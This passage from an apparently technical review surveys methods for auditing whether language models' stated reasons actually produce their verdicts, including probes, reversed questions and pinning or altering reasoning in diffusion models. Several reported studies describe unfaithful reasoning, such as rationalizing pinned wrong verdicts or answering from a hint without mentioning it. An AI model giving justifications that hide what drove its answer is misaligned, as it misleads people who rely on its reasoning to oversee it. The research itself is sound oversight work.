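A successful probe may have detected only a leaning. In some of Jo's runs, for example, the reading was "walk" just before the model recommended driving. Jo also tested the reading method on unrelated text, and it returned "drive" 83 per cent of the time, so a "drive" reading was weak evidence, though a "walk" reading was informative.

The probe may instead be detecting how hard the question is. If most hard questions in a data set have the answer "no", a probe trained on verdicts can succeed by recognising hard questions. This kind of information is available early. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe at the first reasoning step predicted whether the reasoning would go wrong, with an AUC of 0.79. Four attempts to use that signal to correct the errors failed.

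A probe applied in the middle of a chain of thought may detect only the next word, rather than the final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and recorded its activations just before it first named a wrong candidate. From these activations, one probe identified the candidate the model was about to name 96.6 per cent of the time. Another probe identified the final answer only 22.1 per cent of the time, compared with 18.6 per cent for guessing.

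This explanation works less well for a probe placed before the reasoning, where the next word is rarely the verdict. It also failed in a second experiment by Han and colleagues, in which Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions. There, the final answer was easier to decode than the next option mentioned. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8 per cent of the time and the correct one 11.5 per cent. The probe was therefore detecting something about the model's verdict, beyond the difficulty of the question or knowledge of the right answer. The two experiments differed in model, task and type of probe, and Han and colleagues couldn't determine which difference reversed the result.

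Steering adds evidence that a direction in the activations can influence the verdict, but it doesn't show that the verdict was fixed. If anything, a high flip rate suggests that the verdict could still change. Steering also doesn't show how much the direction matters in an ordinary run, because at $\alpha = 8$ the researchers add eight times the average difference between "yes" and "no" at every token, far more than the model would normally encounter.

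A failed attempt at steering is also hard to interpret. Han and colleagues steered the model along their probe's direction at the point where it gives its answer, and none of 400 answers changed. They concluded that their method wasn't working and drew no conclusion about the model. A more direct test of early commitment would add $w$ only at the colon and then let the model write without further steering. Neither Cox and colleagues nor Esakkiraja and colleagues did this.

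### Asking the question in reverse

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used a test that needs no access to activations. They asked a model "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". If the model's reasoning concludes "no" both times, at least one answer is wrong, and something other than the facts may have determined that answer.

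Gemini 2.5 Flash did this with the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat, the model compared hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. Asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 runs, often on the grounds that the comparison makes no sense for places on different continents.

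The researchers built 4,834 such pairs about places, films, books and people, and collected ten answers to each question from 15 models. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Across all questions of that type, its share of "yes" answers was at least 5 points away from half.
3. The correct answer to the question it did worse on was the opposite of that general bias.

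GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49 per cent, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 0.37 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget had 0.04 per cent, or two pairs. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. Ambiguous questions can also produce contradictory answers. Before the researchers tightened their filter, the rates ran from 3.2 to 19.6 per cent. They estimate that about 2 per cent of the remaining pairs are ambiguous, which would be enough to account for the lowest rates.

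The wording of a question may also change which facts a model recalls, and the model may then base its answer on those facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always said yes when asked whether the 1999 film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and when asked the reverse. It dated *Puratchikkaaran* to 1990 in one response and to 2013 in another. When the researchers asked for the date directly, with extended reasoning switched off, the model said it didn't know. It could have chosen a date to fit "yes", or guessed a date and then reasoned correctly from it.

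Among models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, a median of 52 per cent of those pairs involved only changes of fact, like the film dates. A median of 18 per cent involved a change of argument with the facts held constant, as with the river, and differences in recall can't explain those. The researchers also trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to predict, from activations before the reasoning, how often the model would answer yes to a given type of question. The best probe explained about two thirds of the variation on question types left out of its training. That figure is probably somewhat too high, since they picked the best result from many layers and token positions.

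An auditor could run this test unchanged on a diffusion model, because it requires only prompts and answers. But the test detects a bias towards the word "yes" or "no", and a predetermined verdict can take other forms. A model that refuses every loan would answer "no" to "Should the bank approve this loan?" and "yes" to "Should the bank refuse this loan?". Those answers are consistent, so the pair would pass, even if nothing about the applicant could have changed them.

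## Recording when the verdict and the reasons settle

A diffusion model guesses the content of every open position at each denoising step, so an auditor can watch a verdict form without training a probe. The auditor only needs to save the guesses during the run and compare the timing of the verdict and the reasons. But a verdict can first appear at one step, stop changing at another and become permanent at a third, and researchers who report early answers don't all count the same step.

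### What to log

An auditor can add code to the sampler that copies its data without changing the model or its choices. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) did this for DiffusionGemma by wrapping the function that decides which positions to accept. Each time the sampler called that function, they saved the accepted positions and the entropy at each one. The whole study took about 0.9 hours on one data-centre graphics processor.

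An auditor checking for planned conclusions should log the token on the canvas at each step and position, the model's top few candidates with their probabilities, and whether the sampler kept the token. The log also needs the canvas length, block length, remasking rule, number of steps, temperature and random seed, because changing just one of these can make the verdict settle at the end of a run instead of the start.

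After the run, the auditor marks which positions hold the verdict and which hold the reasons. In free text, Yeom and colleagues locate the answer with a fixed rule and treat everything printed before it as reasoning. This works for numbers and option letters but not for a Python function, whose body is both the working and the answer. Tokens can also be misleading. Kim and Choi (2026) note in *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs* that a space or bracket can change the token that contains an option letter without changing the chosen option.

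### First appearance, commitment and lead

Let $\hat{v}_k$ be the model's leading candidate for the verdict at step $k$, and $v$ the verdict in the finished text. The first appearance of the verdict is the earliest step at which they match:

$$f = \min\{k : \hat{v}_k = v\}$$

The verdict's lead compares its commitment time $c_v$ with the commitment times $c_i$ of the positions $R$ that hold the reasons:

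$$\text{lead} = \operatorname{median}_{i \in R}(c_i) - c_v$$

If the lead is positive, the run is answer-first in the sense that Yeom and colleagues use.

In this invented example, a masked model has to say whether 91 is a prime number. The label "Verdict:" is already on the canvas, and the model fills in the reason "91 is 7 times 13" and the verdict "no", keeping one word per step.

| Step | Leading candidate for the verdict | Word the sampler keeps |
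|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 91 |
| 2 | yes | is |
| 3 | yes | times |
| 4 | no | 7 |
| 5 | no | no (the verdict) |
| 6 | no | 13 |

"No" first appears in step 1, as little more than a guess. "Yes" replaces it in step 2, since 91 looks like a prime. By step 4 the canvas contains "times", which suggests a product, and the candidate returns to "no". The sampler keeps "no" in step 5, which is the commitment time. The words of the reason settle in steps 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a median of 3, so the lead is 3 − 5 = −2 and the run is not answer-first. Using the first appearance instead of the commitment time would give 3 − 1 = 2 and the opposite conclusion.

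The median also does not show that "13", which the reason needs to be complete, settled after the verdict. For a short justification, listing the commitment times of the words the argument depends on is safer than relying on the median.

Kim and Choi measure stabilization, the step from which the leading candidate always matches the final answer. It falls between first appearance and commitment. In the example it is step 4, when one of the five words in the reason was still missing. They applied the measure to LaViDa, a masked model that answers questions about images, with 128 positions, 64 steps and no division into blocks. On a visual search test, the answer stabilized at step 6.4 on average and became permanent at step 23.7. When it stabilized, 89.4 per cent of the positions before the answer were still unwritten. On two other tests the shares were 98.1 and 96.2 per cent. These shares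 include formatting, and Kim and Choi had stopped the model from ending its replies early, so some of the unwritten text may have been filler.

A similar measure exists for left-to-right models. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as continuations at each point in a text, and finds where the preference stops changing. In the main versions of tasks designed to delay the verdict, Qwen3-4B's preference settled on average 17 to 31 tokens before the answer was readable.

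### Padding, ties and reopened positions

Asaria and colleagues wanted to know how closely DiffusionGemma follows the order of the page. They took every pair of tokens in a reply and checked whether the one further left had settled first. With $N$ pairs in total, of which $A$ settled in page order, $D$ in reverse order and $T$ at the same time, Kendall's rank correlation is

$$\tau_b = \frac{A - D}{\sqrt{N\,(N - T)}}$$

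A value of 1 means strict page order, 0 means no tendency either way, and −1 means strict reverse order. Two of the 15 pairs in the reply about 91 are reversed ("times" settled before "7", and "no" before "13"), so $\tau_b$ is (13 − 2)/15, or 0.73. The order of settling can therefore follow page order closely even when the verdict settles before a crucial reason.

They ran DiffusionGemma 100 times on each of six kinds of task, using 20 prompts with five random seeds each. JSON is a data format in which each value has a named field.

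| Task | $\tau_b$ | Tokens accepted per call | Pairs accepted in the same call |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.51 | 25.5 | 28% |
| Completing code | 0.43 | 23.0 | 49% |
| Writing code from a description | 0.60 | 19.8 | 19% |
| Short factual answers | 0.46 | 5.8 | 50% |
| Open-ended instructions | 0.50 | 12.6 | 11% |
| JSON | −0.04 | 8.5 | 72% |

Except with JSON, the model tended to follow page order, but not strictly. Even this limited result required several corrections, which an auditor would also need to make.

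The first concerns padding tokens, which DiffusionGemma settles very early, as in the two-sentence answer on photosynthesis. When Asaria and colleagues included them, $\tau_b$ was about −0.9, as if the model wrote backwards. The figures in the table cover only the reply's tokens.

Ties are harder to deal with. On mathematics, code and open-ended prompts, the sampler accepted about 13 to 26 tokens per call, enough for a verdict and a one-sentence reason to settle in the same call. It could accept that many because its budget limits their total entropy to 0.1, and the average entropy per token was only 0.002 to 0.012. A tie leaves the order unresolved, but it doesn't mean the model worked out the two parts together. An auditor could lower the budget so that fewer tokens settle at once, but the result would describe the slowed-down model and might not apply to the one in use.

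DiffusionGemma also reopens positions. Over the 600 runs, Asaria and colleagues counted 4,524 cases in which an accepted position lost its token, and only 220 runs had none. Their log records when the sampler first accepted a token at each position, which may differ from the commitment time in the other 380 runs. Reopening hardly affected the averages. In mathematics, $\tau_b$ was 0.58 in the runs without reopening and 0.51 overall. But it could matter a great deal for a single verdict, because the first accepted token may not be the final one. An auditor should therefore log the last change at each position. The same applies to the sampler in *Don't Commit Alone* (2026), which can edit visible tokens until it has finished a block.

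The size of the units also affects how sequential a reply looks. When Asaria and colleagues grouped the mathematics replies into bins of 4 tokens, the correlation between the order of the bins and the order of the page was 0.59, compared with 0.91 for bins of 64. They had first concluded from a smaller run that the model writes in blocks of 16 tokens, but dropped the idea when the larger run showed no jump at that size. Almost any reply will look more sequential when compared by paragraph than by word.

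Pooling different tasks obscured how well another measure, the model's confidence, predicted correct answers. In mathematics, low entropy at acceptance predicted a correct answer with an AUC of 0.75. For factual questions the AUC was 0.47, no better than guessing. The pooled AUC was 0.44, which made confident answers look more likely to be wrong, because the tasks differed in both their usual entropy and how often the model was right. Averaging the lead across easy questions, hard questions and forms could mislead in the same way.

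### Forms with a verdict field and a reason field

Many organisations would want a model to give its judgment in a form, with one field for the decision and another for the grounds. With a left-to-right model, the designer can put the grounds first to ensure that the model writes them before the decision. The JSON result suggests that putting the grounds first does little for DiffusionGemma, whose settling order was almost unrelated to the order on the page.

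The many ties can't account for a $\tau_b$ as low as −0.04. With 72 per cent of pairs tied, $\tau_b$ would still be $\sqrt{1 - 0.72}$, or 0.53, if all the others settled in page order. But the test used short records from 20 prompts, not decisions with grounds, and much of the disorder could come from brackets and field names, which are easy to predict wherever they appear. The result shows that the auditor can't infer the order of settling from the layout of the form and has to time the two fields directly, but it doesn't show that the decision field settles first.

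The arithmetic test in which Yeom and colleagues reserved a slot for the answer is closer to a real form. The slot came after 280 positions of reasoning, yet LLaDA's answers settled 2 per cent of the way through the run (about step 6 of 281) and Dream's settled 0.7 per cent of the way through (about step 2). When the same models wrote freely on competition mathematics, their answers settled 23 and 42 per cent of the way through. The problems also differed, since one set had four options and the other had open answers, so the slot may not be the only cause of the earlier settling.

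Many of Dream's early answers were premature. Dream got 55.3 per cent right without intervention and 69.7 per cent when the researchers kept the answer slot closed until halfway. Delaying a word of the reasoning by the same amount gave 55.8 per cent. Keeping the answer slot closed corrected 18.0 per cent of all answers and made 3.6 per cent wrong that had been right. A company that uses such forms could do the same at little cost, although Yeom and colleagues caution that the answer may matter only because it is an unusually influential token.

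### Two findings about early answers

Li and colleagues tested LLaDA on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and recorded when the correct answer first became the model's top candidate. They counted only the problems the model eventually solved.

| Remasking rule | Block length | By a quarter of the steps | By half of the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence | 32 | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Random | 256 | 88.5% | 97.2% |

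The idea that diffusion models have the answer long before they finish is based on the 97.2 per cent figure. The two rows differ in both block length and remasking rule, so comparing them can't show which caused the gap. The figure also counts first appearances, and in the example about 91 the first appearance was a guess that later changed. Random remasking solves fewer problems (63.8 per cent against 71.3 in a test with a shorter canvas), so the ones it solved may have been easier.

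Block length alone can greatly change both measurements. Kim and Choi cut LaViDa's block length from 128 to 8 on the visual search test and changed nothing else. The step at which the answer stabilized rose from 6.4 to 53.8, and the unwritten share fell from 89.4 to 1.7 per cent. Part of this difference comes from the logging, since the log held no candidate for the answer until the sampler reached the block containing it.

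Some early answers do stay the same. In one problem from Li and colleagues, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white fibre. Halfway through the run, "The answer is 3" was in place while the calculation 2 / 2 = 1 was still masked, and the answer was still 3 at the end. They also built a sampler that fills in all the remaining text at once when the answer looks settled. With it, LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K went from 77.1 to 77.9 per cent.

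Kohut, Shykula and colleagues (2026) had less success with the same sampler in *Just on Time*. In their rerun, LLaDA fell from 74.5 to 64.4 per cent and Dream from 81.1 to 68.6. Differences in set-up may explain some of the drop, but evidently an answer that looks settled can still change.

Kohut and colleagues also work out how often a favoured token should lose its place. Suppose the leading candidate is $r$ times as probable as the runner-up. The runner-up then has a share of $1/(1+r)$ of the probability that the two hold between them, and it needs a half to draw level. If the model's probabilities are accurate, this share moves like a gambler's money in a fair game, which has no tendency to rise or fall. The chance that it ever reaches a half is then at most its present size divided by a half:

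$$P(\text{overtaken}) \le \frac{2}{1+r}$$

The bound is about 2 per cent for $r = 90$ and 50 per cent for $r = 3$, so an auditor shouldn't treat a threefold preference as a settled verdict. It assumes that the right token is one of the two and that the probabilities are accurate. Kohut and colleagues suspect that inaccurate probabilities are why some of the lost accuracy didn't come back even at very strict thresholds.

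Wrong answers can settle early too. On a test of reasoning about images, LaViDA's wrong answers stabilized when 97.1 per cent of the text before the answer was unwritten, compared with 98.5 per cent for correct ones. Li and colleagues found a different pattern in LLaDA, whose wrong answers on GSM8K mostly changed for the last time in the final fifth of the run. LaViDA only had to pick an option letter, which may be easier to settle on than a number.

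Yu and colleagues' results seem at first to contradict the idea that answers settle early. They hid the values of several variables in a passage of about 1,000 tokens and asked LLaDA to combine them in a formula, with the answer placed before the reasoning. They used a single block of 256 positions and recorded the answer's commitment time, the step at which it had no masks left. The third column gives the commitment time when they made LLaDA fill its positions from left to right, and the last column gives its approximate accuracy under low-confidence remasking.

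| Formula | Low-confidence remasking | Left to right | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X + Y + Z$ | step 10.1 | step 10.0 | 99% |
| $X + Y - Z$ | step 12.8 | step 10.1 | 55% |
| $(X + Y) \times Z$ | step 63.1 | step 11.9 | 35% |
| $(X - Y \times Z) \times W$ | step 203.1 | step 13.4 | 1% |

Low-confidence remasking postponed the harder answers, even though they were at the top of the page. Yu and colleagues argue that this gives the model time to reason first. But the extra time didn't help on the hardest formula, where only 1 answer in 109 was right. There the sampler was probably filling every easier position first. Answers to the second formula, by contrast, settled almost as early as those to the simple sums, and their accuracy barely improved after step 20. A late verdict on its own is therefore weak evidence that the model derived it from the reasons.

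### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the remasking rule. Under random remasking, the sampler keeps the verdict at a random step. With one token per step, this happens halfway through the run on average, whatever the question. In the test by Li and colleagues, 88.5 per cent of the correct answers had appeared by the quarter mark, when about three quarters of the answer positions would still have been masked. Under a strict left-to-right rule, commitment time depends on the verdict's position in the text. Commitment time reflects the model's certainty only if the rule uses certainty, as low-confidence remasking does. With the other two rules, an auditor learns more from the candidates than from commitment time.

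When the rule does use certainty, a problem's difficulty affects when its answer settles, as the sums and products show. Yu and colleagues saw a weaker effect on competition mathematics, where answers settled at about step 49 for the easiest problems and step 72 for the hardest.

The length of the canvas also affects how much of the reasoning settles after the answer. When Yeom and colleagues tested LLaDA on competition mathematics, the share was 80 per cent on a canvas of 256 positions, 77 per cent on 512, 46 per cent on 768 and 2 per cent on 1,024. On short canvases, the model often fixed its answer early and then kept writing until the space was full.

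The wording of the prompt also affects which settles first. With a canvas of 512 tokens, the verdict settled before the reasoning in 15.9 per cent of LLaDA's GSM8K replies. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised this to 24.5 per cent.

Some of these early answers were avoidable mistakes. Yeom and colleagues restricted the sampler to keeping tokens within 16 positions of the leftmost mask, which corrected 59.5 per cent of the errors in answer-first replies and 16.4 per cent of the other errors. They had not assigned replies to the two groups at random, so the groups may differ in other ways. On competition mathematics, this restriction cut the share of answer-first replies from 73.9 per cent to zero.

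Training explains most of what remains. Yu and colleagues report that when the prompt asked for the answer first on GSM8K, the left-to-right model Qwen lost 67 per cent of its accuracy, Dream lost 46 per cent and LLaDA lost only 4 per cent, a stability they call order robustness. Dream retains some tendency to settle text in page order, which helps when the answer comes last. On competition mathematics, at most 2 per cent of its reasoning settled after the answer. When the answer comes first, the same tendency makes Dream settle it before the reasoning. A reserved slot at the end of the page overrode this tendency and made Dream answer almost at once.

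The order of writing explains only part of Qwen's loss. On the hidden-variable problems, putting the answer first reduced Qwen's accuracy by 68 per cent but LLaDA's by only 26 per cent, even when LLaDA also had to write from left to right. When LLaDA has to fill in the answer first, its network still predicts the reasoning in the same pass, and those predictions may help.

### Eight squares or nine

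DiffusionGemma can revise a verdict after accepting it, unlike LLaDA, Dream and LaViDa. For example, after accepting 9 as the number of squares between 400 and 800, it changed its answer to 8.

Engels and colleagues also recorded the model's predictions before the 9. At step 3 they were still split between one-digit and two-digit answers, with 12 as the leading two-digit candidate. The model then favoured 9 with moderate confidence, much lower than its confidence in the final 8.

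A log of first acceptances could date such a verdict too early, to the step when the sampler first accepted any number in that position. The answer changed while the model was filling in its reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning changed it, but this is a single run and nobody altered the reasoning to test that. It is also unclear whether the model was correcting an error, because 9 is right if 400 counts.

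In other runs, the model settled on an early answer before its reasoning had converged, and kept it. Engels and colleagues saw this even when a different answer would not have shifted the later words.

They suspect lock-in in another task too. The model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. In successful runs, it first wrote the 3, used it to calculate the later terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". In some failures, "Gold" rose to second or third place among the candidates but never to first. If a log held only the leading candidate, a blocked revision would look like a verdict without a rival.

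Engels and colleagues leave open how often DiffusionGemma writes an answer and then justifies it. They suggest that if the answer converges in a single step and a convincing explanation takes many more, the model probably reached the answer by a shallower route than the one it describes. Yeom and colleagues warn against treating an early answer as a guess, since the network reads the whole question in every step. Results from LLaDA's simplest sums support both points. Each reply had to include the total and a list of the numbers the model had added. The total settled at about step 10, but the list became reliable only around step 87. The written list therefore can't have been the source of the total, yet 99 per cent of the totals were right.

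## Testing whether the reasons affect the verdict

A sampler trace shows when the verdict and the reasons each settled, but not whether either influenced the other. When LLaDA did simple sums, its total settled long before its list of the numbers it had added. If the list had come first, a different list might still have changed the total. To test for influence, an auditor has to change part of the reply or the prompt and let the model fill in the rest again.

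### What an auditor can change

Suppose the auditor fixes "Verdict: true" at the end of the bat reply and lets the model write the reason. If the model writes that bats have no working eyes, the verdict shapes the justification. The auditor can also fix the reason and let the model write the verdict, to test whether the verdict depends on the reason. A third test, which checks whether the verdict is predetermined, is to change the evidence in the prompt and let the model write the whole reply. None of these tests shows when the verdict became readable or when it settled, so the auditor still needs the trace.

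Pinning means holding chosen words in place, and it is easy in a masked model. The auditor puts the words on the canvas before the first step, and the sampler doesn't change them because they aren't masks. DiffusionGemma's sampler can rewrite any position, so the auditor has to put the pinned words back at every step. Overwriting the vector at each pinned position would also be sensible, because the vector would otherwise still carry the model's own prediction.

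An auditor can fix the verdict and have an infilling model write the reasons between the question and that verdict, which is an ordinary use of the model. A left-to-right model can continue from altered reasons, but if it is to write reasons for a fixed verdict, the verdict has to come before them, so the auditor changes the format as well as the verdict.

### Wrong verdicts and altered reasons in fact-checking

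In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) pinned both verdicts and reasons in LLaDA-8B. The test used 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence, verdicts and justifications written by people. LLaDA received each claim with its evidence as questions and answers, and returned a verdict of "True" or "False" with a short justification in JSON. The canvas had 64 positions, about 48 of them for the justification, and the sampler filled one position per step. Devasier kept the justifications short because longer ones often gave the verdict away with phrases such as "this claim is false because".

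LLaDA's verdict settled within the first few steps, whether it was requested before or after the justification. LLaDA was right on 86.2 per cent of claims when the verdict came first on the page and 89.0 per cent when the justification came first. So requesting the justification first changed the layout but didn't make LLaDA reason before settling on a verdict.

Devasier then pinned the wrong verdict for each claim and let LLaDA write the justification. Another language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, sorted the results:

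| What LLaDA wrote for the wrong verdict | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| A justification that supported the correct verdict instead | 44% |
| A justification with logical errors | 37% |
| A justification with invented facts | 13% |
| Other failures | 6% |

Devasier counts the last three rows as rationalization, which gives 56 per cent. The figure describes how LLaDA handles a verdict that conflicts with the evidence in its prompt. LLaDA's own early verdicts are usually right, so ordinary runs would probably involve less distortion. An auditor would also want the error rate with the correct verdict pinned, because a model of this size makes some logical errors anyway.

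In the opposite test, Devasier gave LLaDA the justifications it had written for wrong verdicts and let it fill in only the verdict. Devasier masked words such as "true", "refuted" and "incorrectly" to stop the model from copying the answer. Accuracy was 57.3 per cent with these justifications and 97.1 per cent with the human-written ones from AVeriTeC.

One claim was that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed to the US Supreme Court on 26 October 2020. The evidence confirmed the appointment but contained no dates. The altered justification gave the date as 26 September, and LLaDA rejected the claim. Another claim was that the United Nations had removed Jammu and Kashmir from a list of unresolved disputes. According to the evidence, the territory had never been on the relevant agenda. The justification treated "never listed" as "removed", and LLaDA accepted the claim.

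These altered reasons reduced LLaDA's accuracy far more on true claims than on false ones. It got 17.2 per cent of the true claims right and 73.4 per cent of the false ones. Devasier attributes the gap partly to the masking. Text that argues against a claim still contains words like "hoax" and "satire", while text that supports a claim loses most of its clear signals. LLaDA then seems to rely on a prior that claims sent to fact-checkers are usually false.

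That assumption would have helped it here, because the three accuracy figures imply that about 71 per cent of the claims were false. A program that always answered "False" would have beaten LLaDA's 57.3 per cent. The result is good evidence that reasons against a claim can overturn LLaDA's verdict, but much weaker evidence that reasons in favour can.

### Why reasoning first lowered accuracy

Devasier also kept the verdict position closed until LLaDA had filled in a set share of the other tokens.

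| Share of tokens filled in before the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2% |
| 25% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 79.2% |
| 75% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 71.9% |

The 25 per cent delay probably made no difference because the first 10 to 16 tokens LLaDA filled in were brackets and field names. Accuracy fell steadily at longer delays. With 500 claims, sampling error is about 3 percentage points either way at the top of the table, so a 14-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

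When Devasier tracked the leading verdict through these runs, it was often correct early but changed as the justification grew. Devasier calls this refinement drift. On this account, LLaDA makes small mistakes in the justification, treats them as context, and eventually replaces a correct verdict with one that agrees with them. The test with pinned justifications makes this plausible, since LLaDA's verdicts did follow bad reasons against true claims.

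The final accuracy of 71.9 per cent is also almost exactly what LLaDA would score by always answering "False". LLaDA may therefore have drifted towards its default answer as the canvas filled up, and not changed its verdicts because of particular errors. Measuring accuracy separately on true and false claims would help to distinguish these explanations. If LLaDA was drifting towards "False", nearly all the new mistakes would be on true claims.

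Yeom and colleagues found the opposite effect in their arithmetic test, where keeping the answer slot closed until halfway raised accuracy for both LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5, a version with further training. LLaDA-1.5 rose from 87.5 to 90.6 per cent. Devasier's halfway delay lowered accuracy by 7 points, so the length of the delay can't explain the difference.

The tasks are a more likely cause. A sum needs intermediate results, and a written step can supply one. In Devasier's test, the evidence was already in the prompt and LLaDA mostly had to compare it with the claim, so a summary added little information and another chance to make a mistake. An easier task would also explain why the verdict settled so early, since low-confidence remasking tends to fix easy answers first. Yu and colleagues found that LLaDA's average confidence in its answer was about 0.99 on their simplest sums and 0.55 on the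 hardest. The arithmetic test also allowed 280 tokens of reasoning, compared with about 48 for fact-checking.

Delaying any token that the model is ready to place may do harm. Yeom and colleagues controlled for this by delaying a reasoning token instead of the answer. In LLaDA, this disrupted the order in which tokens were filled in even more than delaying the answer did, but it helped much less. The same control in the fact-checking test would show how much of the loss comes from delaying the verdict specifically.

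Devasier concludes that LLaDA's verdicts depend strongly on its justifications. This holds when the justification is already there before LLaDA chooses the verdict. In an ordinary run, however, LLaDA fixed its final verdict within a few steps, before it had written most of the justification. An auditor who only altered the reasons would find that they can change the verdict, but could easily miss that they are rarely written in time to do so.

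### Changing the evidence

Devasier's tests didn't change the evidence, so they don't show whether the verdicts were predetermined. LLaDA could have memorized some of the claims from its training data and produced its verdicts without using the evidence. To check, an auditor could change the evidence on the Barrett claim to state that the Senate rejected her. If LLaDA still answered "True", the evidence in the prompt would not have determined its verdict.

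New evidence can change a verdict through the written reasoning or through a shortcut from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes these two paths. An auditor can separate them by swapping the evidence while keeping the reasons pinned.

Take the loan model again. The auditor collects reasons that the model wrote about an applicant with a small debt and others that it wrote when the debt was large, then pins each set under each prompt. These approval rates are invented:

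| | Reasons from small-debt runs | Reasons from large-debt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt states a small debt | 60% | 35% |
| Prompt states a large debt | 50% | 20% |

Changing only the reasons lowers approvals by 25 or 30 points, while changing only the prompt lowers them by 10 or 15. Most of the debt's effect therefore comes through the reasons. If changing the prompt affected approvals but changing the reasons didn't, the verdict would depend on the debt but not on the reasons, which would be post-hoc. If all four figures were 60 per cent, neither the debt nor the reasons would affect the approval rate.

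In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) ran part of this test on a left-to-right model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B. They gave it multiple-choice exam questions with hints towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they chose one response that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied its reasoning, one sentence at a time, into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations at each length.

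The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The model also wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often when it had seen a hint, so it probably questioned itself less. The reasons did help to produce the answer here, so they weren't post-hoc, but a reader would still not have learned about the professor. Altering the reasons can reveal that a verdict depends on them without revealing what shaped them. (Macar and colleagues selected questions on which the hint was effective, so the result doesn't measure how common this is.)

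An auditor should also change details that shouldn't affect the verdict. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates whose résumés were identical except for the name, which suggested the candidate's race (Black or white) and gender. The name affected which considerations the model wrote about. If changing the name changes the verdict, the verdict depends on the prompt and so isn't predetermined, but it depends on a detail that should be irrelevant.

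### How easily an answer flips in DiffusionGemma

In August 2026, researchers measured how much DiffusionGemma's answers depend on its chain of thought. They pinned the chain of thought from a finished reply, replaced varying shares of it with random tokens, and had the model produce the answer again. The control runs kept the original chain of thought. The measure, susceptibility, is how often the answer flips compared with the control.

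One way to calculate it is to average the flip rates $q_f$ over the shares $f$ that were replaced, then subtract the flip rate $q_0$ in the control:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{f} q_f - q_0$$

Here $n$ is the number of different shares. The table gives invented counts for the question of whether 91 is prime and the question about bats, with 20 runs per cell.

| Share of the reasoning replaced | Flips on 91 | Flips on bats |
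|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1 | 0 |
| 25% | 4 | 0 |
| 50% | 7 | 0 |
| 75% | 10 | 1 |

For 91, the flip rates are 20, 35 and 50 per cent, which average 35. The control flipped in 5 per cent of runs, so the susceptibility is 30 points. For bats, the flip rates average 1.7 per cent and the control never flipped, so the susceptibility is 1.7 points. The model's verdict on 91 therefore depends on its reasoning, while its verdict on bats hardly does.

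Guessing would produce the 50 per cent in the last row, because a random yes or no differs from the original answer half the time. A numerical answer could change in nearly every run, so susceptibility is comparable only between questions with the same kind of answer.

The researchers used problems from four families: trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, counting tasks, hard arithmetic, and tasks that required the model to compute something and then transform the result. Three language models rated each problem's difficulty, given only the problem and its correct answer. The researchers took the median commitment time of the answer over five runs with different random seeds. Harder problems tended to have higher susceptibility and later answers.

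They then split the problems by susceptibility and tracked the entropy of the answer and of the chain of thought through one run per problem. The answer settled before the chain of thought did on problems with low susceptibility, but stayed uncertain until the chain of thought had settled on those with high susceptibility. One would expect this if DiffusionGemma answers easy problems directly and adds the working afterwards, but works through the harder ones.

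The result supports using commitment times as a first screen, since they take much less computation to collect than hundreds of altered runs. But it is a correlation from one model on a small set of short problems. Difficulty alone could explain it, because a model that is less certain on hard problems could both settle on its answers later and change them more easily. One run per problem is also too few to tell how reliably the model settles on a particular answer only after its reasoning. Finally, the model can calculate the correct answers to these problems, which isn't true of many verdicts.

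### Do random tokens only confuse the model?

Random tokens might change an answer by disturbing the network, even if the network never used the words they replaced. They should disturb DiffusionGemma less than most models, because it was trained on text containing random tokens. But in an ordinary run, DiffusionGemma replaces those tokens as the text settles, whereas the test pins them in place until the end. With LLaDA, an auditor can leave the altered positions masked instead of filling them with random tokens, since masks are how missing text is normally represented in LLaDA's input.

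The control with intact reasoning shows how often the verdict flips when nothing has changed, but it doesn't measure how often random tokens flip it just by disrupting the text. To measure that, the auditor could put the same number of random tokens where they shouldn't matter, such as in a polite closing sentence. If this flips the verdict as often as replacing the reasons does, the flips caused by replacing the reasons are not evidence that the verdict depends on them.

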